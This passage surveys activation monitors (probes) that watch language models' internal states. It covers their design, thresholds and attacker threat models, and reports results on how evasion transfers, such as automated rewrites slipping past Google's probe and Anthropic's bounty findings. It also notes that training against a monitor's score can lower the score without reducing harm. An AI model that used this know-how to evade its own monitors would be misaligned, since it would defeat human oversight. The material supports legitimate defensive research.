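# Attacker access and the transfer of evasion between activation monitors

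## How activation monitors work and what it means to evade one

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and returns a suspicion score. AI companies use these monitors to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons, and to catch models that misbehave unprompted. A monitor adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the model has already computed the numbers the monitor needs. The more obvious method, asking a second language model whether each conversation is harmful, works fairly well but can nearly double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first.

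### From text to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it based on the tokens that came before. By the middle of the stack, the numbers for the word "key" may reflect whether the conversation is about pianos or ransomware. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Reflection AI's model Beam, each activation holds 5,120 numbers. Each number reveals very little on its own, but patterns across them carry a lot of information about the text. A classifier can learn these patterns from labelled examples, and a small monitor that does so is called a probe.

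Suppose a model writes a 300-token reply. A monitor reads the model's activations, scores each token, combines the 300 scores into one, and compares the result with a threshold.

Designers differ on which layers a monitor should read. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read a single layer from the middle of Google's model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations of every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, and found that detection got worse as they dropped layers. Scoring the full list still takes little compute. By their estimate, an all-layer probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

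The simplest scorer is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the monitor then averages over tokens, which is mean pooling, the whole calculation is

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_j$$

where $S$ is the text, $n$ is its number of tokens, $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation for token $j$, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights. The monitor adds a constant $b$ and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm when $\sigma(f(S)+b)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Training consists of finding the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that bring the score close to 1 on harmful examples and close to 0 on harmless ones.

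If a text has three tokens whose weighted sums are −1, 3 and 4, and $b$ is zero, the mean is 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88. This is below a threshold of 0.9, so the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that used the highest token score instead of the mean would raise an alarm, because the sigmoid of 4 is about 0.98.

### Other ways to score and combine

A multilayer probe scores each activation with its own small neural network. "Multilayer" refers to the layers of that network, not to how many of the model's layers the probe reads. The network lets the probe respond to combinations that a weighted sum can't express, such as one number being high only when another is low.

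An attention probe pools token scores differently. It learns two lists of weights, one to decide how much each token counts and another to score the token, and it outputs the weighted average. It can therefore ignore most of a text. Designers usually give it several "heads", which are parallel copies with different weights. Maximum-based probes keep only the highest-scoring token for each head. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) introduced an approach between these two, which averages over a short sliding window and then takes the highest window. Some probes also have a memory. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes one for Beam that updates a small internal state at every token, so that each score reflects the conversation so far.

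The choice of pooling matters a great deal on long texts. If the ten tokens of a harmful passage score 4 and the other 990 tokens score −1, the mean is −0.95, almost the same as if the passage scored −1 too. Taking the maximum fixes this but gives a long harmless text many more chances to produce a stray high score. Kramár and colleagues saw both failures in probes trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones, which they made by surrounding requests with whole code repositories.

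| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within short windows, then maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% |

They selected the windowed design for further work. The mean-pooled linear probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so the 99% figure is due to the length of the prompts rather than to the probe having learned nothing.

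### Sparse-autoencoder detectors

A sparse-autoencoder detector adds a sparse autoencoder before the classifier. This network re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few components, called features, from a very large dictionary. It learns the dictionary by reconstructing the original activation from those few features. Researchers hope that single features match recognisable concepts more often than single numbers in the raw activation do.

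Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, built detectors of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their dictionary had about 512,000 features, of which about 64 were active at a typical token. They took each feature's highest value in the text, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes of training examples, and fitted a linear classifier to those. The pooling happens before the scoring, so the classifier receives information about which features appeared in the text and how strongly.

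Given enough training data, these detectors beat plain linear probes on raw activations. Taking maxima was important to that result, but doing the same with raw activations made detection worse. This makes sense if a feature's highest value is meaningful and the highest value of a single raw activation dimension mostly isn't. The advantage was less dependable when the test data differed from the training data. In two of four such comparisons, the feature-based detector did worse on the unfamiliar data than a plain probe that had matched it on the familiar data.

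### Thresholds and error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both and never lowers either. In practice, a defender picks a tolerable false-positive rate, which determines the threshold and therefore the recall.

Setting the threshold then requires only harmless traffic. Say a defender collects 1,000 harmless conversations and will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. They run the monitor on all of them and set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, say 0.82. Ten conversations, or 1%, score above it. They then run the monitor on 200 harmful test conversations. If 150 score above 0.82, recall is 75%.

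When harmful conversations are rare, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can still raise far more false alarms than it catches real cases. On a service with a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, this monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 75 real cases. Cunningham and colleagues mostly worked at a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public collection of real user conversations. However, lowering the allowed rate makes a monitor miss more harmful text. The Beam monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages when Alfano and colleagues allowed it to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations, and 65.0% when they allowed 1%.

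The third common figure, AUROC, involves no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. It is handy for comparing designs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used it to compare pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens, and reported 0.952 for the last token alone, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. (No pooling rule seems to be best everywhere.)

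But a monitor with a high AUROC can still detect attacks very poorly. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read model internals against twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. One detector had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family, but its recall was 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a false-positive rate of 7.6%. The other 88.6% of those attacks must have scored between the two thresholds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports another monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of only 64% at its 5% setting.

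Thresholds also become inaccurate, or are inaccurate from the start, when the harmless traffic used to set them doesn't resemble real use. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the same detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on tidy instruction data, the actual rate on prompts from real users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. The threshold was too low because the tidy prompts scored lower than real ones. The actual rate can also be lower than intended, as with the Beam monitor, which flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions at its 5% setting.

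### Evasion and degradation

Evasion happens when harmful behaviour scores below a monitor's fixed alarm threshold. Degradation happens when the monitor becomes less able to separate harmful from harmless behaviour, wherever the threshold is set. People often confuse the two, but a small example shows the difference. A monitor with a threshold of 5 scores four harmless and four harmful cases, and then the scores change in one of two ways.

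| Situation | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | Recall at threshold 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 100% | 1.0 |
| All scores fall by 5 | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Only harmful scores fall | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 0% | 0.5 |

After either change, every harmful case evades the monitor, so the two look equally bad if judged by recall alone. After the first change, the monitor still ranks every harmful case above every harmless one. Moving the threshold from 5 to 0 restores perfect detection, and the defender can find the new threshold by repeating the sorting procedure on harmless traffic alone. After the second, no threshold helps. To catch all four harmful cases, the defender would also have to flag all four harmless ones.

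A monitor can also degrade without being evaded. If the harmless scores rose to between 6 and 9 while the harmful scores stayed the same, the monitor would still flag everything harmful, but it would be useless because it would flag everything harmless too.

Whether recalibrating the threshold is enough to restore a monitor depends partly on what has changed. An update to the monitored model can shift the scores of all its traffic, and recalibration may then be enough. A user who crafts a single conversation changes only that conversation's score, so recalibrating on ordinary traffic would leave the threshold where it was. A drop in recall at an old threshold is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has stopped working. Similarly, an unchanged AUROC on ordinary test data does little to show that nobody can evade the monitor.

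### Monitors in use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used activation monitors on real traffic. Experiments by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only prompts, not the model's replies. When choosing thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all traffic is harmless. They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one trigger the safeguard, and a language model judges the rest.

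Anthropic's design builds on *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. In Anthropic's later system, a linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, smoothing its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike doesn't trigger it. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as text. The final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which scored conversations without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic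 to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

The first stage can flag exchanges that readily because an alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't itself cause a refusal. But a harmful exchange that stays under the probe's threshold never reaches the second classifier. OpenAI's internal monitoring has a similar order. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

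A defender worried about the first stage could add a second monitor beside it, and could keep that monitor's existence or details secret. The second monitor might be an attention probe on the same layer, a linear probe on a later one, or a sparse-autoencoder detector. Each of these reads the same model's computation in a different way. An evasion transfers when it also works on a monitor that the attacker didn't use to find it. Suppose the second monitor catches 90% of harmful responses in ordinary tests. It might still catch 90% of those that evade the first monitor, or it might catch none, and we can't tell which from its ordinary recall.

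## What an attacker may know and change

Whether an evasion also works on a second monitor depends partly on how the attacker found it. Someone with the first monitor's exact parameters can exploit its quirks, which the second monitor may not share. Someone who knows only that a probe exists has to look for text that would fool probes in general. For this reason, security researchers attach a threat model to any claim about a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal here is always a harmful response that scores below the alarm threshold. Knowledge and capabilities vary a lot, and an attacker can have much of one and little of the other. An outsider may have read everything published about a monitor and still be able to change only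 the text of a prompt.

### What the attacker knows

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write an attacker's knowledge as a list of four items:

$$\kappa = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, \mathbf{w})$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of input features, $f$ the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimises), and $\mathbf{w}$ the learned parameters. The original experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, but the scheme also fits activation monitors. For a probe, $\mathcal{D}$ is the labelled conversations, $\mathcal{X}$ is the activations at particular layers and tokens, $f$ covers the type of probe and its pooling rule, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the learned weights. The alarm threshold belongs with the parameters, although a defender can change it without retraining.

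Someone who has the first three items can usually train a near copy of the monitor, approximating the fourth without a leak. A keyed monitor is designed to prevent this by taking its detection direction from a secret random draw instead of from the data. Someone who lacks the original data can collect similar conversations, guess the algorithm and train a surrogate monitor. Demontis and colleagues write this attacker's knowledge as $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{\mathbf{w}})$, where a hat marks an approximation. $\mathcal{X}$ has no hat because they assume the attacker knows the features exactly.

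This assumption is mild for images, since anyone can read the pixels, but strong for activation monitors, because calculating activations requires the model's weights. Anthropic has published that its probe for Claude Sonnet 4 was linear and read every layer, which reveals much of $f$ and $\mathcal{X}$. But an attacker without Claude's weights can't calculate its activations. They would have to train their surrogate on another model's activations, so it would differ from the real monitor in its inputs as well as its parameters.

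When a company hosts an openly released model, an attacker can download the same base model and compute its activations on their own hardware. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that such hosting is common, and give Qwen and Kimi as examples. The attacker's activations may not exactly match those of the hosted model, because the provider may have fine-tuned it or stored its weights at lower precision.

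### Feedback from the deployed monitor

An attacker may also learn from the deployed monitor's reactions. The four-part scheme leaves this out because Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker can't query the real classifier. The monitor may return an exact score, a yes or no, or nothing. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes levels of query access to language models by how much detail the user gets back and how much control they have over generation.

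Anthropic's service gives yes-or-no feedback with some detail. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops a reply, the customer's software receives a refusal marker, a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The documented response contains no score. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, so customers can tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

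However, the decision that a customer sees may not be the activation monitor's decision. In Anthropic's published two-stage design, an alarm from the probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier. On a service that works this way, a customer who receives a reply can't tell whether it stayed under the probe's threshold or triggered the probe and then passed the second classifier.

Some monitors give no feedback because the provider reviews alarms later without telling the user. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of evading the monitor. Over 20 attempts, the chance that at least one evades it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the monitor visibly blocks the failed attempts, the attacker knows which one worked and can reuse it. With a silent monitor, the attacker doesn't know, and the provider has about 18 flagged conversations to investigate. Aremu and colleagues use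 a stricter test in which the attacker loses if the monitor flags the first harmful response, so the chance of success would stay at 10% in this example.

### Adaptive, no-box and black-box attackers

Aremu and colleagues treat a monitoring method as a family of monitors that share an algorithm but have different secret keys. An attacker is adaptive to that family if they query at least one of its members and use the returned score or decision to generate or select the attack. The monitor they query can be the deployed one or a surrogate on their own computer. If the attacker's preparation doesn't depend on the output of any member, the attacker is non-adaptive.

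By this definition, someone who rewords a request fifty times because the model keeps refusing is non-adaptive, since the feedback comes from the model, not a monitor. An attacker who has never contacted the service is still adaptive if they test a single prompt on a home-made probe and then decide to use that prompt.

A no-box adaptive attacker knows the monitoring algorithm but has no access to the deployed monitor or its key. A black-box adaptive attacker can also query the monitor. Aremu and colleagues tested only no-box attackers and make no claim about black-box ones. They otherwise assume a strong attacker, who can send unlimited queries to the hosted model, has unlimited computing power, and knows the base model and the distribution from which the provider draws keys.

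No-box access sometimes amounts to full access. Many providers use guard models, which are separate classifiers that read text, and the most popular ones are free to download. If a guard model is deterministic and public, the attacker's surrogate is an exact copy of the deployed monitor, so any input that evades the surrogate also evades the monitor.

Carlini and colleagues use "adaptive" more broadly, for any attack tailored to the details of a defence. An attacker who designs a prompt around a published pooling rule, without running any monitor, would be adaptive in their sense but not in the sense of Aremu and colleagues.

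The meanings of "black-box" and "no-box" vary even more. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker who sees a jailbreak detector's score but not its gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each input number. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reserve "no-box" for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access.

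| Source | Term | What the attacker knows | Can the attacker query the deployed classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demontis and colleagues | Black-box | The features, but not the training data or type of classifier | No |
| NIST | Black-box | Little or nothing | Possibly |
| *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* | Black-box | Not the gradients | Yes, and sees the score |
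| Aremu and colleagues | Black-box adaptive | The monitoring algorithm | Yes |
| Aremu and colleagues | No-box adaptive | The monitoring algorithm | No |
| Schwinn and colleagues | No-box | Nothing | No |

("White-box monitor" is different again. It usually means a monitor that reads activations, whatever the attacker knows.)

Authors disagree about which attacker is the most realistic. Demontis and colleagues choose one who can't query the classifier. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, chooses one who can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. For a monitored language model, the same person can fit both descriptions, because a paying customer can always query the model but may get no response from the monitor.

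### What the attacker can change

An ordinary customer can change only text. Schwinn and colleagues note that research on language models sets no limit on how far an attacker may move from the original wording. Image research usually allows only small changes to the pixels. But the attacker still needs a harmful response. Demontis and colleagues describe the same constraint for malware, which must keep working after its author disguises it.

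This constraint gives two ways of counting success. Suppose 100 attempts produce 20 harmful responses and the monitor misses 10 of them. The evasion rate is 50%, but only 10% of attempts both produced a harmful response and evaded the monitor. Aremu and colleagues mainly report the evasion rate, which measures the monitor alone. The second figure also depends on how often the model refuses.

An attacker with deeper access can change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 100,000 of these lists, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the lookup and enter other numbers. If embeddings had only two numbers, and "cat" were (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1), the attacker could enter (0.5, 0.5), which might not match any token. A customer of a hosted service can't send such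 numbers. Schwinn and colleagues regard tests that change embeddings directly as mostly a development tool.

In a small test, *Bounded Reachability* shifted the embeddings of 20 attack prompts by a distance of at most 0.5, in whatever direction lowered the detector's score. The mean score fell from 3.681 to 3.675, and no prompt crossed the threshold of 0. The paper attributes this partly to the margin of about 3.7 being far larger than the limit of 0.5. But the margin is a score and the limit is a distance, so comparing them means little without knowing how quickly the score changes with distance. Rewording a prompt may also move its embeddings much further than 0.5, so the test is good evidence that tiny shifts don't matter but weak evidence about rewording. Raising the limit until the detector failed would have been more informative. Schwinn and colleagues describe this as a standard check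 in image research, where a defence that survives unlimited changes usually indicates a faulty test.

Finally, an attacker may be able to change the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. This changes both the model's behaviour and the activations that a fixed monitor reads. The monitor can therefore become less accurate, even if the person doing the fine-tuning does not know the monitor exists.

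The best evidence on how much we can learn about text-only attacks from tests with these stronger powers comes from a neighbouring problem. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that developers had trained to forget dangerous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input text and six on the model's embeddings, activations or weights. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private text attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions.

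Success with embedding changes also correlated with success by text in the main comparison. The correlations were weaker with the private attack, where the only weight changes the paper lists as still clearly correlated are pruning, which removes weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text. So changing the weights gave a cautious estimate nearly every time, while embedding changes were less reliable. None of these experiments involved a monitor, though, and a model that has kept its dangerous knowledge could still be easy to monitor.

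### Four cases and who is in them

Researchers test monitors with four main kinds of access, and may combine them.

| Case | What it requires | Who could have it | What a result shows about a hosted model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient access to the monitor | The monitor's parameters and the model's weights | The developer; a holder of open weights, if the monitor is public too | How badly the monitor could fail if everything leaked | How often someone without the parameters would succeed |
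| Query access | Scores or decisions from the deployed monitor | An API user or fine-tuning customer, if the service reveals them; the developer | What an outsider could do with the same feedback and number of queries | What happens with a silent monitor, or with more detailed feedback |
| Embedding-space changes | The ability to run the model on numbers instead of text | A holder of open weights; the developer | Whether the monitor is sensitive to changes near a given input | Whether any real text has the same effect |
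| Weight changes | Control over the weights, or over some of the training | A holder of open weights; a fine-tuning customer, within the provider's limits; the developer's own training process | Whether the monitor keeps working after the model changes | What a user of the unchanged model could do |

Only the developer appears in every row, and the developer is normally the defender. An outsider could get the same access through a leak, and an insider could misuse their access.

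Attackers with open weights can run the model on their own computer without a monitor, so they have no reason to evade one there. Their access matters to a defender in two other situations. They may use the open model to practice attacks on a hosted one, and NIST warns that attack prompts found using open models can also work on closed systems. Or they may modify an open model and give it to a company that hosts it behind a monitor.

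Fine-tuning customers can change weights on a hosted service, but there are fewer of these customers than before. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, its self-serve fine-tuning closed on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could keep fine-tuning those two older OpenAI models.

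The developer's training can change the weights more than any customer can, and it can produce an evasion that nobody intended. If a monitor's score affects training, the updates may lower the score without making the model less harmful. A held-out monitor is one whose score developers keep out of training. Its readings can still drift as the model changes, but training doesn't directly reward low scores.

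### Why full access gives a bound and not a forecast

Let $A$ be the attacks available to an outsider who can only write text, and $B$ the attacks available to someone with full access. The second person can do everything the first can, so $B$ contains $A$. If $E(a)$ is the share of harmful responses that evade the monitor under attack $a$, then

$$\max_{a \in A} E(a) \;\le\; \max_{b \in B} E(b)$$

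If the best possible attack with full access evades the monitor 3% of the time, no outsider can evade it more often than that. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, "but not the other way around". The inequality holds only if $B$ contains $A$. A test that allows only small embedding shifts doesn't establish this bound, because the attacker's reworded prompt may lie outside the permitted range.

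Testers never know whether they have found the best attack. If a tester with full access evades a monitor 80% of the time, the true worst case is at least 80%, but an outsider's best rate could still be 5% or 80%. If the tester manages only 3%, either the monitor is robust or the tester searched badly. The best attack with full access sets an upper limit for every attacker with less access, so Demontis and colleagues can call white-box results "empirical upper bounds" on the damage. Schwinn and colleagues call the results of attacks lower bounds because a test may not find that best attack. Only a mathematical proof could bound the worst case from above, and Schwinn and colleagues report that such proofs remain very difficult for language models.

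Searches for evasions often miss ones that exist. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated attacks on language models still did worse than skilled people, partly because text is hard to optimise one token at a time. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that make gradients useless, so gradient-based methods fail while an attacker who can only send queries succeeds. A low evasion rate under gradient access is therefore convincing only if the tester also tried methods that don't use gradients.

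High evasion rates are easier to interpret, and some attacks on activation monitors have achieved them. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that probes can fail when the attacker has strong access, that some designs resisted attack better than others, and that evasion reduced the model's performance on a complex task. An evasion rate doesn't measure this loss in performance, which would matter to an attacker who needs working code.

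Forecasting how often a monitor will fail in use requires knowing how many attackers have each kind of access, how hard they try, and what happens to them if the monitor catches them. Suppose 98% of attempts come from people who know nothing about the monitor and evade it 10% of the time, and the other 2% come from people with a good surrogate who evade it 60% of the time. The overall evasion rate is 11%. A 95% evasion rate from a test with full access would be relevant to this forecast only if some attackers had full access. If a single success could do enormous damage, the 2% of attempts made with a good surrogate matter more than the overall rate, especially if the people who build surrogates also have the worst plans.

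Researchers disagree about how much weight the worst case deserves. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), which proposes a defence for classifiers, argues that worst-case results may be uninteresting for real deployments and that researchers should test against the whole range of attackers. If two classifiers tie in the worst case, it suggests choosing the one that does better against black-box attacks. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and they call success against attackers who are unaware of it a bare minimum. But they also accept that a test should depend on its purpose, so a spam filter facing outsiders should be evaluated differently from a self-driving car's vision system.

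The tie-breaking argument seems right for activation monitors. If two probes both fail completely against an attacker with full access, a defender can't use that result to choose between them, even if one would stop most attackers who can only send text.

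## What tests with limited access have measured

Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI have each tested activation monitors against people or programs that couldn't see the monitor's parameters or the model's activations. In some of these tests, the monitor ran while the attacker worked, so the attacker could change tactics after being blocked. In others, researchers collected the attacks first and ran the monitor on them afterwards. A monitor can do very well on attacks collected in advance and still fail against an attacker who can try again.

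### Tests with the monitor running

Anthropic ran the largest live test, offering testers up to $35,000 for getting past its monitoring system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a linear probe sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. Testers used the model through its API, as a customer would. They looked for a single strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues scored each answer against a checklist of key details and counted it as successful if it scored at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that produced more than five successful answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

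The testers spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, or one every 32 seconds, so they presumably automated many of them. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no strategy that got all eight questions answered. Anthropic had run similar programmes on three earlier systems, none of which used a probe.

| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Strategies that answered all eight |
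|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe, then a second classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The system with the probe has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but testers found only one vulnerability in it. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as easy to break as the two classifiers in sequence, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. These figures assume that finds are independent, which is doubtful when one person's attempts build on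 each other. The test is therefore weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. It is better evidence that the system didn't become much easier to break, which is still useful because the system with the probe adds less than a twenty-fifth of the computation that the oldest one did.

The conditions also changed between systems. Before testing the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with their scoring checklists, raised the top reward, and shifted reward money towards strategies that got more questions answered. The amount of testing varied, and the testers' mix of skills may have varied too. Practice questions probably helped the testers, while harder target questions would have hindered them, so we can't tell whether the changes raised or lowered the rates.

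The testers' skill matters. Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that got the system with two classifiers in sequence to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Automated testing has also improved since then. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anthropic's automated tester Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other. A bounty programme that finds little is therefore good evidence of what motivated testers can do in the time they spend, but not of what the best attacker can do.

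Live testing also reveals little about the probe on its own, because an attempt could fail either because Claude refused or because the probe and then the second classifier flagged it. But live testing covers parts of the system that a test of the probe's scores would miss. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that ordinary software bugs could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

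Kramár and colleagues at Google measured how much an automated attacker gains from a monitor's feedback. They gave a language model up to ten turns to get a harmful response past a monitor, and after each turn told it whether the response had passed the monitor and whether the response was harmful. They used 100 harmful requests and ran the attacker 20 times on each. As a baseline, they calculated how often the attacker would have succeeded by repeating its first turn independently. For example, ten independent tries with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time. The attacker with feedback did worse than the baseline at every number of turns above one.

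Feedback could still be dangerous, because this attacker used it badly and a person or a stronger model might use it much better. The baseline is also concerning, since an attacker with many tries can succeed without learning anything. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

### Attacks collected in advance

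Most of Google's results come from fixed sets of prompts. The researchers made one set of 17,108 jailbreaks by applying published methods to harmful cybersecurity requests. Another set contains 431 requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to disguise their purpose, and the researchers checked that the model's responses were still harmful. They call this second set "adaptive red teaming", but each rewrite was a single attempt with no feedback. They dropped a multi-turn version because it did no better. Monitoring still had some influence on the rewrites, because the researchers had tuned the rewriting instructions on a measure of success that included getting past a monitor.

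| Classifier | Plain harmful requests missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated rewrites missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.7% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 0.5% |
| Attention-trained probe, switched to the maximum | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 43.97% |

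The selected windowed probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than plain requests, perhaps because the odd wording of a published jailbreak makes it easier to recognise. The linear probe showed the opposite pattern, so this isn't true of probes in general. But the selected probe missed over two-fifths of the rewrites, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A defender who had tested only known jailbreaks would have chosen the probe over the text classifier, with no warning that it would miss so many rewrites.

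The rewrites are the more worrying result for limited-access attacks, because an attacker who had never seen the probe's parameters and made one attempt at each request would often have evaded the probe. The set is small, but sampling error alone would move the 42% by only about five percentage points either way.

Anthropic also ran a probe by itself on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best version of the probe, at a refusal rate of 0.1% on public conversations. That version nearly matched a classifier that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply, which they note may understate the attacks' success.

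Alfano and colleagues compared the Iris Cyber Probe, Reflection AI's monitor for Beam, with a text monitor on conversations between users and AI agents. They divided each conversation into passages that contain a distinct request, action or explanation. At its 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. The text monitor, the language model Kimi K3 with a threshold set in the same way, caught 72.7%.

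The gap is much smaller for whole conversations. The probe flagged 94.1% of conversations that contained something harmful, and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. At the same setting, the probe also flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.83% compared with Kimi K3's 7.21%. The probe's main advantage is locating the harm, which matters if the defender wants to interrupt the model at the right moment.

The comparison also favours the probe because Alfano and colleagues trained it on about a million passages, labelled by the same process as the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one pass over each passage. The result is evidence that a specialised probe can beat a general-purpose model on the task the probe was trained for. It doesn't measure resistance to evasion, because the test conversations came from automated attacks on models, ordinary use and outside vendors, and none of these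 sources involved an attacker working against the probe.

### What a replay leaves out

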